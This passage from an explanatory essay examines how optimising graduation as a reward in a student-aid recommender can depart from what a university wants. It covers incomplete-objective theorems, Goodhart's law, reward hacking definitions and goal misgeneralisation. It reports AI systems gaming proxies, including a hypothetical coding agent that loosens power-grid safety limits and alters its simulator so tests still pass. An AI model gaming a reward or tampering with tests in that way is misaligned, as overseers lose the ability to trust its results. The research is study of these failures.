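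The effect need not be real, because the program acts on estimates. Suppose that one of the ten actions is to offer nothing, and that the other nine have no effect in some cluster. If all ten estimates have independent errors of similar size, offering nothing will have the highest estimate only one time in ten, and the program will recommend help that does not work the other nine times.

### One place and two students

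When places are limited, a policy whose reward ignores who succeeds must still choose whom to help. Suppose there is one place, and aid would raise student A's chance of graduating from 45% to 60% and student B's from 10% to 20%. Giving the place to A adds 0.15 to the expected number of graduates, compared with 0.10 for B, so a policy that maximises graduations helps A.

The published system treats each student as a separate episode with no limit on places, so it would recommend aid for both A and B. Someone at the university would then have to choose between them, and the right basis for that choice is the gain from aid. Ranking students by action value would put someone who goes from 85% to 90% ahead of both A and B, although that student gains the least.

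Helping A may be the right choice. Across a thousand such choices, aiding students like A would produce 150 extra graduates, compared with 100 for students like B. Anyone who prefers B has to justify 50 fewer degrees. They might argue that B is already worse off, or that aid doubles B's chance while raising A's by only a third. Neither argument affects the reward. The reward is not biased against B, since it would favour B if aid raised B's chance to 30%.

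*Balancing Efficiency and Fairness in an AI-Based Student Intervention System* (Talk by Students, 2026) summarises a student thesis from Turku University of Applied Sciences in Finland. It states that standard reinforcement learning typically favours the vulnerable students who need the least help to pass. The summary gives no evidence for "typically", and the example above suggests that the pattern depends on where aid has the most effect. The claim is still plausible, and schools judged on pass rates have faced a similar choice with real pupils.

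### A theorem about incomplete objectives

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) ask when optimising an incomplete objective is certain to end badly. In their model, a person relies on a robot to act on the world, but the robot's objective covers only some of what the person cares about.

The model represents the state of the world as $L$ numbers, called attributes, each of which measures something the person values. The person's utility $U$ is continuous and increases with each attribute.

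The attributes compete for resources. A state $s$ is possible only if $C(s)\le 0$, where $C$ is continuous and increases with every attribute. When $C(s)=0$, increasing one attribute therefore requires decreasing another. Each attribute has a minimum value.

The robot's objective is a proxy utility $\tilde U$, which depends on only $J<L$ of the attributes and increases with each of them. The robot optimises completely, meaning it keeps changing the world until the proxy reaches its highest feasible value, or increases the proxy without end if there is no highest value.

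The first theorem is that if the process settles in some state, every attribute the proxy omits is at its minimum there. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to improve an attribute in the proxy. That would raise the proxy, so the process would not have settled. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that this may not be bad for the person, because the minimum could be tolerable.

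Their main theorem gives the condition under which optimising an incomplete proxy is bad. For every level of utility $u$, the set of states that are feasible and worth at least $u$ must be compact, which here means roughly that moving too far in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. This holds, for example, when each attribute brings less and less extra utility for the resources it uses, given some further technical assumptions. If the condition is met, then for any $u$, however low, complete optimisation leaves the person at $u$ or below, provided that some attribute missing from the proxy can fall far enough. Conversely, if the set is not compact for some $u$, there is at least one incomplete proxy that the robot can optimise fully without holding utility below that level.

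A system that ranks posts for readers illustrates the model. Its owner values advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being, and utility is the sum of the four. Limited resources mean that the squares of the four values can add up to at most 100, and none can fall below 0. The proxy contains only revenue and engagement. If all four values start at 4, utility is 16. The system can first use the spare resources to raise revenue and engagement to about 5.8 each, which increases utility to 19.7, close to the maximum of 20. To increase the proxy further, it has to reduce diversity and well-being. It finishes with revenue and engagement at about 7.1 each, diversity and well-being at 0, and utility at 14.1, which is lower than at the start.

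### Which premises hold for student aid

The premise of an incomplete objective clearly holds. The university cares about everything in the table of omissions, and the reward covers graduation alone.

The shared constraint partly applies here, since money for housing grants cannot also pay for teaching, and an hour of compulsory study leaves an hour less for paid work or family. But in the model, a trade-off is unavoidable only at the limit of what is possible. Below that limit, some attributes can rise without others falling, as revenue and engagement did at first in the ranking example. A university that loses many students because they cannot pay their rent is probably well below its limit, so better-chosen aid could increase both graduation and learning.

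The premise of complete optimisation does not hold for the student-aid program. The program chooses among ten actions, its only information about a student is the cluster that contains the student's term, and it was trained on 1,342 cases. It cannot set easier exams or admit different students. The objective also has a ceiling, because a graduation rate cannot exceed 100%. The proof depends on reducing something else always raising proxy utility a little more, which is impossible once every student graduates. An institution under pressure to raise its graduation rate comes closer to the premise, because it has many more actions available than this program does.

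Some of the things a final outcome leaves out can get much worse than others. As long as examiners keep their standards, a graduate has to know enough to pass. Aid cannot cost more than giving everyone the most generous package. The loss to an individual can be much worse. For example, a student may spend six years on a degree and leave with debts and no qualification.

The theorem therefore does not predict that the student-aid system would make the university worse off than before. The step in its proof where the robot shifts resources between attributes still applies to the system on a smaller scale. If one of the ten actions raises the chance of graduation but worsens something the reward omits, a policy that maximises the reward will take that action. How much is lost this way depends on which actions the university lists.

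### Adding terms to the reward

The most direct remedy is to put the missing matters into the reward. For money, the university could use

$$r=\mathbf{1}[\text{student graduates}]-\lambda\times(\text{reais spent on aid}).$$

The weight λ sets the most the university would pay for one more graduate. If that limit is 100,000 reais, λ is 1/100,000, and a package that costs 5,000 reais is worth offering only if it raises the chance of graduation by at least five percentage points. The strong student with a 90% chance of graduating would no longer get it.

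Jiang and colleagues tried a reward of this type in their simulation. At step $n$ of a course of $N$ steps, the reward is

$$R_n=K_g\,g_n+K_\tau\frac{\tau_n}{T_n}+K_{\text{pass}}\,\mathbf{1}[n=N\text{ and the student passes}].$$

Here $g_n$ is the grade in any exam at that step, and $\tau_n/T_n$ is the share of the student's available time that remains after tutoring. In their example, the final grade has weight 0.4 and passing has weight 0.6. They varied $K_\tau$, the weight of free time, and compared a policy learned by a deep Q-network with three fixed rules: no help, constant tutoring, and tutoring until the student's mastery reached a limit such as 85%. Each cell gives the average total reward and the pass rate.

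| Weight of free time | No help | Constant tutoring | Tutoring up to a limit | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.800, 80.8% | 0.959, 99.9% | 0.941, 99.6% | 0.940, 98.6% |
| 0.02 | 0.994, 80.0% | 1.017, 99.8% | 1.067, 99.7% | 1.067, 97.7% |
| 0.05 | 1.309, 82.5% | 1.106, 99.6% | 1.255, 99.4% | 1.318, 95.3% |

With almost no weight on free time, constant tutoring scores highest. At a weight of 0.05, leaving every student alone scores higher than tutoring up to a limit, even though about 17 more students in a hundred fail. The learned policy's pass rate falls by about three percentage points from the lowest weight to the highest. Some of this fall may be chance, because the pass rate with no help also varies by a few points between runs, even though that rule never changes. But random variation is smaller for rates near 100%, so at least part of the fall is probably real.

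The simulation cannot determine the right weight. At a weight of 0.02, the learned policy and the tutoring limit have equal rewards, but two more students in a hundred pass under the limit. Jiang and colleagues write that they usually prefer the policy with the higher pass rate when rewards are equal, so by their own judgement their reward gives passing too little weight. The reward still uses grades as a proxy for knowledge, and simulated students never forget anything, so cramming does no lasting harm.

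Extra reward terms can create new problems when they reward a means as if it were an end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) constructs an example in which the reward gives a little credit for reaching a useful intermediate state, and shows that a policy with the highest average reward may then stay in that state and never reach the goal. Similarly, if a university paid for every term of enrolment as well as for the degree, the policy could keep students enrolled without getting them to graduate. Free time and money are safer additions than enrolment, because people want them for their own sake.

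Fairness is harder to quantify in a reward. The Finnish thesis used a reward with a penalty for each intervention and a severe penalty for neglecting students who are disabled or come from deprived areas. In its simulation, based on records from the Open University in Britain, the resulting policy sent automated messages in about 76% of cases, made personal contact in 6% and offered tutoring or counselling in 18%. The summary in Talk by Students reports a statistically significant rise in completion among vulnerable students but does not give its size. It acknowledges as a major limitation that the simulated students respond exactly as past records would suggest. The fairness rule is a penalty inside the reward, not a constraint as the summary calls it, so a large enough gain elsewhere in the reward could outweigh it.

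### Budgets and floors

A true constraint cannot be outweighed. The university could keep graduation as the only thing to maximise and restrict the permitted policies:

$$\max_\pi P_\pi(\text{graduation})\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_\pi[\text{cost}]\le B\quad\text{and}\quad P_\pi(\text{graduation}\mid\text{group }k)\ge f_k\ \text{ for every group }k.$$

This way, officials only need to know their budget $B$ and the lowest graduation rate $f_k$ they would accept in each group. They don't have to state what a degree is worth in reais.

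With 100 students like A, 100 like B and 100 places, giving every place to the A group produces 70 graduates, 60 from the A group and 10 from the B group. A graduation floor of 15% for the B group would require giving that group 50 of the places. Then 15 members of the B group and an expected 52.5 of the A group graduate, for a total of 67.5, which is 2.5 fewer than without the floor. Officials who set the floor are therefore still trading some graduates for fairness, and they may not know how many unless someone calculates it. A floor of 25% would be impossible to meet, because only 20% of the B group would graduate even if all of them received aid.

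Once a constraint is met, the policy gains nothing from meeting it by a wider margin. Money left in the budget has no value to the policy, so it will spend the last real even if that raises a student's chance by only a tenth of a point. After the B group reaches 15%, the policy has no incentive to raise it to 16% unless giving places to that group also adds the most to the overall total.

A budget also creates a technical problem, because the student-aid system considers one student at a time, but whether A should get a place depends on who else needs it. One solution is to subtract a fixed penalty from the reward for each recommendation and raise the penalty until the number of recommendations matches the number of places. In the example with one place, any penalty between 0.10 and 0.15 of a degree would leave A as the only student recommended for help. Enforcing floors also requires information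 missing from the state, whose features are all academic, so someone would have to track results by group separately.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the equivalent of a floor works in their theorem's setting. If the robot must hold every unmentioned attribute at its starting value, a suitable proxy rises only when the person's utility rises. They add that this is difficult in practice because the list of attributes to protect is probably long and partly unknown. A university, likewise, can set a floor only under something it has thought of and can measure.

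### What a human reviewer can detect

A third answer is that none of this matters much, because the system only makes recommendations and a sensible person will reject the bad ones. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) studied how experts in intensive care treat such recommendations. They rebuilt the AI Clinician, a well-known program that recommends doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for patients with sepsis. Like the student-aid system, it groups cases into clusters and learns from the final result, here survival or death.

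The participants were 24 intensive care clinicians from one American hospital system. Each chose treatment for four real patients from past records while thinking aloud. They made one decision without the program and three with it, and the later cases included more explanation of its advice. The researchers chose moments when the program's advice differed from the usual treatment.

When clinicians saw the program's advice, they made the same choice about 42% of the time. They would have matched it 33% of the time without seeing it. Explanations made them more confident and made the program seem more useful, but did not noticeably change how often they agreed with it. Seven clinicians ignored the advice throughout. Twelve negotiated, in Sivaraman and colleagues' term, for example by accepting the fluid but not the drug, changing the dose, or delaying part of the treatment. Three accepted or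 rejected each recommendation as a whole, and two followed at least part of every recommendation.

These clinicians did not simply accept the program's recommendations, but their reported objections were mostly about the particular patient or medical convention. Eight expected the program to follow the treatment guidelines. Others found its doses implausibly small, or wanted to examine the patient before deciding. Each clinician's trust in the program also tended to stay much the same across types of patient, so they would have had trouble noticing that the program was worse for some patients than for others. The sample was too small to test differences in agreement reliably, and since nobody knew the right treatment, the study cannot show whether overruling the program helped.

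A larger experiment did measure the quality of decisions. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026), 228 American critical care physicians reviewed a series of difficult cases, with advice from a different program on all but one. A panel of five sepsis experts had already rated every possible treatment. Physicians who saw a single recommendation chose an optimal treatment 56.3% of the time, compared with 47.1% without advice, but the difference was not statistically significant. Always following the advice would have led to an optimal treatment only 31.8% of the time, so the physicians corrected much of what was wrong with it, often by choosing a treatment close to the one recommended.

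This is good evidence that experts can improve on a poor recommendation when their profession has a standard for judging individual cases. Simulation studies of unsafe advice also rely on such a standard. One of the planted errors in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* is a dramatic increase in vasopressors for a patient whose blood pressure is already high. In the pilot for *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, doctors agreed 93% of the time with the ratings of recommendations as safe or unsafe.

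A policy with the wrong objective can make recommendations that each look reasonable. A reviewer could approve aid for student A, a note that no place is available for student B, and a hundred more recommendations like these without noticing that students like B never get a place. Suppose a policy recommends aid for 30% of students from one group and 20% of equally needy students from another. A reviewer who sees 20 students from each group would expect about six recommendations for aid in the first and four in the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In a table of 500 students from each group, the figures would be about 150 and 100, a difference that chance would rarely produce.

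The same applies to patients. The researchers in the 2026 study analysed 6,928 past cases together. Overall, the program's advice seemed better than the original doctors' decisions, but it was significantly less valuable in two kinds of complex case.

Individual review works better when a conversation can reveal what the final outcome leaves out. An adviser who talks to the physics student can learn that she wants to be a nurse, and can ignore a recommendation designed to keep her in physics. Debts, exhaustion and family duties may also come up. Cost and fairness between groups usually will not, because they depend on what happens to everyone else.

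Overruling a recommendation also leaves the reward unchanged. In the interactive version of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, a person reviews the whole state of the world at regular intervals and can replace the robot's objective or switch the robot off. If the robot never wastes resources, the person can keep gaining by naming the attributes that currently matter most, but only while the world changes slowly compared with the interval between reviews. A university would need regular reports on cost, learning and results by group, and a committee with the authority to rewrite the reward. The first report would show spending but not careers, and the committee would have to decide several times whether to keep the reward before the first students advised from their first term had graduated.

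## How optimising a proxy parts from the intended outcome

In the student-aid system, graduation is a proxy reward, a measurable stand-in for the outcome the university wants. People choose a proxy because it tends to rise and fall with the intended outcome. Reward hacking occurs when a policy raises the proxy reward while the intended outcome gets worse.

### Hackable rewards and hacked policies

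Suppose that the university could measure the intended outcome and write it down as a reward. Let $J(\pi)$ be the expected return of policy π under that intended reward, and $\tilde J(\pi)$ its expected return under the proxy. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call the two rewards hackable if the set of available policies contains a π and a π′ such that

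$$\tilde J(\pi')>\tilde J(\pi)\quad\text{and}\quad J(\pi')<J(\pi).$$

If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are unhackable, and no increase in the proxy return can lower the intended one. Hackability therefore depends on which policies are available as well as on the two rewards. The discounted graduation reward and the plain graduation rate are hackable by this definition, because at γ = 0.99 the fast plan described earlier earns a higher discounted return than the slow one but produces fewer graduates.

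*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) instead compares the optimised policy with a fixed base policy, such as current practice, and counts the result as reward hacking only if the optimised policy has a lower true return. The two definitions can give different results, as in this invented example, where the university wants students to graduate with a good command of their subject.

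| Policy | Graduate | Graduate with a good command of the subject |
|---|---|---|
| Current practice | 60% | 50% |
| Learned policy, lightly optimised | 66% | 54% |
| Learned policy, heavily optimised | 70% | 52% |

The step from 66% to 70% makes the rewards hackable by Skalse and colleagues' definition. The last policy is not hacked by Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, because it still beats current practice. A university can use Laidlaw and colleagues' definition when deciding whether to adopt a system at all, and Skalse and colleagues' stricter definition when deciding whether to keep optimising.

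Laidlaw and colleagues also require the proxy to correlate positively with the true reward under the base policy. Without this requirement, a reward for dropping out would count as a hacked proxy for graduation, when it is simply the wrong reward. They measure the correlation over individual steps, which makes it harder to interpret when rewards are terminal. Under current practice in the table, the correlation between the two results is 0.82 across students. Across terms, with ten terms per student and no discounting, the correlation is 0.91 because both rewards are zero in nine terms out of ten.

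### The four forms of Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to break down once people use them for control. The popular version is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms behind this: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

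In regressional Goodhart, selecting for a high score on the proxy also selects for noise in it. Suppose the university expands the degree programmes with the highest graduation rates. Each rate depends partly on how much students learn and partly on how leniently examiners mark. If the two parts are independent and normally distributed, and leniency accounts for half the variance, then when a programme's rate is ten points above average, only about five of those points come from learning. The university still gains, but less than it expected. *Embedded Agency* (2019), which Garrabrant co-wrote, treats this as the easiest form to deal with, since someone who knows how noisy the measure is can correct for it.

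The correction matters much more if a few errors are very large. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) models the measure as the goal plus an error. If the error is normally distributed, stronger selection merely becomes less and less useful. If extreme values are much more common in the error than in the goal, the measure and the goal are negatively correlated among the best-scoring cases. The model does not fit graduation rates exactly, because they cannot exceed 100%, but something similar can happen. If five programmes in a hundred teach badly and pass almost everyone, a university that picks the five with the highest graduation rates will pick those.

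In the extremal form, optimisation pushes the proxy outside the range in which anyone observed its correlation with the intended outcome. For example, a university's graduation rate might have varied between 50% and 70%, with students learning most in the years when it was highest because good teaching raised both. If the university then aims for 98%, better teaching might bring the rate to 80%, but the rest would have to come from something else, such as exams that nobody can fail. The old records contain no sign of this, so the problem is harder to foresee than selection on noise.

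Causal Goodhart comes from a mistake about what causes the outcome. Say the university wants more people in skilled work, and finds that 70% of graduates have it, compared with 30% of dropouts. If half of that gap comes from better schooling before university, 100 extra graduates will add about 20 skilled workers, rather than the 40 implied by the raw comparison. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the example of question answering, where informative answers tend to be both longer and better. A scoring model may then learn to reward length, and selecting for high scores produces longer answers that are no better. An experiment that varied the supposed cause could reveal the mistake, but more records of the same kind would not.

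In the adversarial form, people adapt to the measure. An examiner who knows that the department's budget depends on graduation may pass a student who should have failed. Skalse and colleagues cite a 2001 newspaper report that universities rejected their most qualified applicants to look more selective and climb the rankings. The student-aid program can run into the other three problems by itself, but this one requires someone who knows the target and has something to gain, as the staff of schools and training agencies did.

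### Why randomised policies make almost every proxy hackable

Skalse and colleagues asked how close a proxy must be to the intended reward to be unhackable, meaning that optimising it can never do harm. In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which matter equally to its owner. A reward for the attic and bedroom alone is unhackable, because the loss from a dirty kitchen can never outweigh the gain from cleaning another room. A reward for the attic alone is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together. In settings this simple, an omission is harmless if everything left out matters no more in total than any single thing the reward includes. A graduation reward would meet this condition only if cost, learning, time and debt combined never outweighed one degree.

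Even this limited safety requires that the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, rather than choosing at random. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over all policies, including those that choose actions at random, two rewards are unhackable only if one of them is constant or both rank every policy the same way. Their abstract mentions only the constant case, in which every policy scores the same and there is nothing to optimise.

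Random choice has this effect because it creates policies between the others. In the next hypothetical example, the first three plans rank in the same order by graduation as by learning.

| Plan | Graduation | Average learning score |
|---|---|---|
| Basic support | 50% | 40 |
| Moderate support | 60% | 70 |
| Intensive support | 80% | 80 |
| Coin toss between basic and intensive | 65% | 60 |

The coin toss produces more graduates than moderate support but less learning, so the two rewards are hackable after all. Moderate support would have to lie the same fraction of the way between the other two plans on both scales to rule out such a reversal for every lottery. It lies a third of the way on graduation, so its learning score would have to be 53.3. If every policy meets this condition, the two scales rank all policies identically.

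Skalse and colleagues show that the result also holds for policies that look only at the student's current state, a group that excludes a lottery held once at the start of a degree. They use the fact that expected return is a weighted sum of how often the policy takes each action in each state. The result holds even if we consider only policies that are nearly optimal, or only those that are nearly free of randomness, because each of those sets still contains a continuous range of policies.

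### What ten actions change

The student-aid policy always recommends the action with the highest estimated value, so it is deterministic. With ten actions and, say, eight clusters, there would be $10^8$, or 100 million, such policies. The result is different for a finite set like this one. As long as at least two of the policies behave differently, every intended reward has some unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. Such a proxy may rank two policies as equal when the intended reward does not, or vice versa, but it never reverses their order.

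This proves only that a safe proxy exists, not that graduation is one. Graduation is hackable if even one policy produces more graduates than another but a worse overall outcome, and among 100 million policies there is probably such a pair. Human review also takes the system outside the finite set, because the policy becomes a mixture when staff accept a recommendation for some students in a cluster and reject it for others.

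The university can shrink the set further, to two policies. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) applies the definition to such a pair, the best policy under a repaired proxy and a reference policy. A committee could apply it to current practice and one proposed replacement. If the replacement produces more graduates and is no worse on what the university wants, graduation is unhackable on that set. The committee would still need independent evidence about learning and cost, but only for those two policies.

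Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict, because a proxy counts as hackable even if the only reversal involves a policy that no training method would ever find. They recommend using learned rewards to produce a policy in a controlled setting, then validating that policy before relying on it.

### Why the true reward can rise and then fall

Optimising a hackable proxy often helps at first. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, tested how often further optimisation then lowers the true reward. They built small artificial environments, such as grids with terminal squares, drew a true reward at random, and blended it with a second random reward in different proportions to make proxies of varying quality. They then optimised each proxy more and more strongly and tracked the true reward, which rose and then fell in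 19.3% of the experiments. Because the rewards were random, this figure does not estimate how often the same happens with proxies that people design for a purpose.

One explanation for why optimising a proxy can lower the true reward is geometric. Each policy corresponds to a point whose coordinates record how often it takes each action in each state, and the possible policies fill a region with flat sides. Optimisation moves the point in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. If that direction is less than 90° from the best direction for the true reward, both rewards rise. When the point reaches a side of the region, it has to move along that side, and the new direction may lower the true reward.

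Suppose that giving rent support to another tenth of students raises graduation by one point and a learning score by three. Putting another tenth on an easy study plan also raises graduation by one point, but lowers the learning score by one. A policy that maximises graduation expands both programmes at the same rate, so the learning score rises by two points at each step. Once every student who needs rent support has it, only the easy plans can expand, and each further step lowers the learning score by one point while graduation keeps rising by one.

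Karwowski and colleagues derive a rule for stopping in time. The designer supplies an angle θ, the furthest that the true reward's direction might be from the proxy's. Optimisation stops when

$$\frac{\text{gain in proxy return}}{\text{distance moved}}<\sin\theta\times\lVert\tilde R\rVert,$$

where $\lVert\tilde R\rVert$ is the length of the proxy's direction vector. In the example, the proxy's vector is (1, 1), with a length of 1.41, and the true reward's is (3, −1), at an angle of 63° to it. The threshold is therefore about 1.26. While both measures expand, the proxy gains 1.41 per unit of distance, so optimisation continues. When only the easy plans can expand, the gain drops to 1, and the rule stops the process just before learning begins to fall.

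The rule prevented every such fall in the experiments, but on average it gave up between 10% and 44% of the true reward, depending on the environment, because it stops as soon as any true reward within the angle could fall. It also gives no guarantee if the designer sets θ too low. To set θ, a university would need to know how far graduation can diverge from its real aims, which it cannot learn from a record of graduations.

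### Staying close to current practice

Laidlaw and colleagues limit how far the learned policy may move from the base policy. They tested this in simulations of traffic, a pandemic and blood-sugar control, among other settings. In the traffic simulation, the true aim was to cut total commuting time, and the proxy was average vehicle speed. The two agreed well under ordinary driving. In all the settings, optimising the proxy without a limit broke the correlation and left the true reward lower than under the base policy. Adding a penalty for moving away from the base policy raised the true reward above the base policy's level.

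They recommend measuring the distance between policies by how often each combination of state and action occurs, since a small change in actions can lead to very different states. If $\mu_0$ and $\mu$ are those frequencies under the base policy and the new one, the chi-squared divergence is

$$\chi^2=\sum \mu_0\left(\frac{\mu}{\mu_0}-1\right)^2 .$$

It grows quickly when the new policy makes a rare combination common. To see why such a limit works, scale both rewards to a standard deviation of 1 under the base policy, let $r$ be their correlation, and let $g$ be the rise in average proxy reward. The true reward consists of a part that moves with the proxy and an unrelated remainder, and a policy at a given distance can lower the remainder only so far. It follows that the true reward cannot fall if

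$$g\ge\sqrt{1-r^2}\;\sqrt{\chi^2}.$$

The gain $g$ cannot exceed $\sqrt{\chi^2}$, so the policy has to achieve at least 60% of the largest possible proxy gain for the distance it moves when the correlation is 0.8, and at least 80% when it is 0.6. A designer can therefore let the policy move further when the proxy correlates more strongly, provided someone has estimated $r$ under current practice.

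### Imitating the cases that succeeded

Some training methods stay near current practice automatically. They collect past cases, keep the successful ones, and train a policy to imitate the actions in them. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, works out what this achieves. If $\pi_0$ is the policy behind the records, $Q(s,a)$ the chance of success after action $a$, and $V(s)$ the average chance in state $s$, the new policy is

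$$\pi_+(a\mid s)=\pi_0(a\mid s)\,\frac{Q(s,a)}{V(s)}.$$

Suppose half the students in a cluster receive a housing grant. Of these, 60% graduate, compared with 40% of the others, and the grant causes the difference. Among the graduates, 60% had a grant. The new policy therefore gives grants to 60% of students instead of 50%, and the graduation rate rises from 50% to 52%.

This gain depends on what Russo calls action-influence, the squared ratio of the standard deviation of $Q$ across actions to its mean, which here is $(0.1/0.5)^2$, or 0.04. The relative gain, two points on a base of 50, is also 0.04, and Russo proves that the two are always equal for a single decision. Imitation can therefore improve the policy very slowly when the choice of action has little effect on success, but imitation never lowers the true success rate.

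That guarantee requires success to mean true success. A university that does not want to wait for graduation might instead imitate the treatment of students who passed all their first-year courses. Russo's Proposition 7.1 compares the two for a single decision:

$$\frac{\text{gain from imitating proxy successes}}{\text{gain from imitating true successes}}=\sqrt{\frac{\tilde I}{I}}\times\rho .$$

Both gains are in true success, which here is graduation. $\tilde I$ and $I$ are the action-influence for the proxy and for true success, and ρ is the correlation, across actions, between an action's effect on the proxy and its effect on true success. A high $\tilde I$ means the proxy separates the actions sharply, so imitation moves the policy further. The correlation determines how much of that movement is toward true success.

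Suppose that imitating graduates would raise graduation in a cluster by two percentage points, and that a proxy has four times the action-influence of graduation. The ratio is then twice the correlation, because the square root of 4 is 2. With a correlation of 0.6, the ratio is 1.2 and using the proxy raises graduation by 2.4 points. With a correlation of 0.4, the ratio is 0.8 and the rise is only 1.6 points, which is 0.4 of a point less than from waiting for graduation. The proxy does equally well at a correlation of 0.5, and with a negative correlation it leaves students worse off than under current practice. These figures assume that staff follow the new policy for one decision and then return to their old practice, and they ignore errors from limited data.

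Raising the threshold for success can turn a helpful proxy into a harmful one. Russo gives an example with 100 options that each produce a score between 0 and 1. One reliably scores about 0.9. The other 99 average 0.5 but are volatile, with many results near 0 or 1. If success means scoring above 0.8, the good option succeeds about 92% of the time and a typical volatile one about 30%, so imitating successes strongly favours the good option. If the threshold is 0.99, the rates fall to about 1.5% and 6%, and imitation favours the volatile options. A university that counted only near-perfect final grades as success could likewise favour volatile options over reliably good ones.

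### A theorem about objectives that score only outcomes

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) make a much more alarming argument about very capable systems. They call an objective consequentialist if it scores only the outcome, not how the system produced it. The graduation reward is consequentialist in this sense. Adding intermediate rewards would not necessarily change that, because an outcome in their model can be a long series of observations. An objective that scores actions directly, such as by how closely they match an expert's, is not consequentialist.

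In the model, a designer has a true reward $r^*$ for every outcome but can give the agent only a proxy $\hat r$, fixed in advance. The agent knows its environment thoroughly and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. Marklund and colleagues judge the result against two baselines:

- $V_0$ is the best expected true reward from a policy chosen without any knowledge of the environment or the designer's wishes. An untrained humanoid robot would fall over and do no harm.
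- $\bar V$ is the best expected true reward when a capable agent maximises a reward unrelated to the designer's wishes, and $\bar\sigma$ is the standard deviation of that result.

They expect $\bar V$ to be far below $V_0$, since rearranging the world to suit an arbitrary goal would probably destroy much of what people value. They call performance catastrophic if it is below a threshold $V^\dagger$ between the two. Under their assumptions, an agent can reach the threshold only if

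$$\mathbb I(r^*;\hat r)\;\ge\;\frac1p\;d_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(\mathrm{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\middle\|\,\mathrm{Bern}(\bar V+\bar\sigma/2)\right).$$

The left side is the number of bits the proxy contains about the true reward. On the right, $d_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how different two weighted coins are, one landing heads with probability $V^\dagger$ and the other with probability $\bar V+\bar\sigma/2$. For each outcome, a capable agent that aims for it has some average chance of success across environments, and $p$ is the highest such chance. If $V^\dagger$ is 0.5 and $\bar V+\bar\sigma/2$ is 0.001, the second factor is about 4 bits. With $p$ at one in a million, the designer would have to convey at least about 4 million bits. The number is so large because most acceptable outcomes turn out to be impossible, so the designer needs to identify a great many acceptable ones.

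The theorem assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent and identically distributed, so learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and extend the theorem to groups of outcomes with equal value, but they still allow no learning from one group to another. Human preferences do not fit this assumption, because someone who dislikes one blackout will dislike nearly all of them. The theorem also assumes that the true reward is independent of which outcomes are attainable.

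Student aid is far from meeting these conditions. If the outcome is whether a student graduates, a good adviser can often bring it about, so $1/p$ is close to 1 and no longer makes the requirement enormous. The program's knowledge of its environment is also far from complete. Marklund and colleagues have in mind something closer to a coding agent that runs the software for a power grid and receives rewards for fewer outages and for passing simulated tests. Such an agent might loosen the safety limits that trigger protective shutdowns, then alter the simulator so that the tests still pass. Engineers could forbid each trick once they knew about it, but they could not list all of them beforehand.

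### Whether weak optimisation is safe

There is support for the view that the student-aid program is too weak to hack anything. Manheim and Garrabrant write that the importance of Goodhart effects depends on how strongly the proxy is optimised. Marklund and colleagues also prove, in what they call Goldilocks' Law, that however few bits the designer can convey, optimising some proxy by some limited amount does better than $V_0$. This requires that the policies which look equally good without information really differ. The law does not guarantee the improvement for a proxy that someone has already chosen.

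Optimising a proxy only weakly may still cause harm. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, a theoretical comparison of ways to optimise language models, points out that a small change in policy can concentrate on an exploit near the starting point. Even a large change can be harmless if the proxy remains accurate along the way. An error that adds the same amount to every score has no effect, because the ranking stays the same.

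Suppose advisers already put 10% of students in a cluster on an easy study plan, from which 90% graduate, having learned little. The other 90% of students take a demanding plan, from which 60% graduate. One round of imitating graduates raises the easy plan's share only from 10% to 14%. Learning falls in that first round, though by an amount few people would notice. If the university retrained the policy on new records each time, the easy plan's share would reach 46% after five rounds and 87% after ten.

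A degree lasts about five years, so ten rounds would take half a century, and weak optimisation does protect the student-aid system from this kind of drift. A hospital that learns the result of each case within a month could retrain often enough to see the drift in a few years. A program that picks the action with the highest estimated value, as de Lima and Krohling's does, would put the whole cluster on the easy plan in the first round if its estimates were accurate.

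### When the reward is right and the learned aim is wrong

A trained system can also pursue the wrong goal even when the reward is correct, a failure called goal misgeneralisation. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a program on a video game with a reward for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right of the level, so a policy of going right earned as much reward as one of seeking the coin. When they placed the coin elsewhere, the program often ran skilfully past it to the right-hand end.

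A more capable adviser than the university's present one could fail in a similar way. Suppose it earns 1 for each graduation and was trained on records from years when any student who completed enough course hours graduated. The university then adds a compulsory thesis, but the system keeps arranging extra courses very efficiently, and students accumulate hours without finishing. Scoring the bad behaviour with the written reward distinguishes this failure from reward hacking. Endless courses without a degree earn 0, so the reward is not at fault, and the university needs more varied training cases. If the system had instead raised graduation by steering everyone into courses that teach nothing, it would earn 1 for each student, and more data would only make it better at steering students that way.

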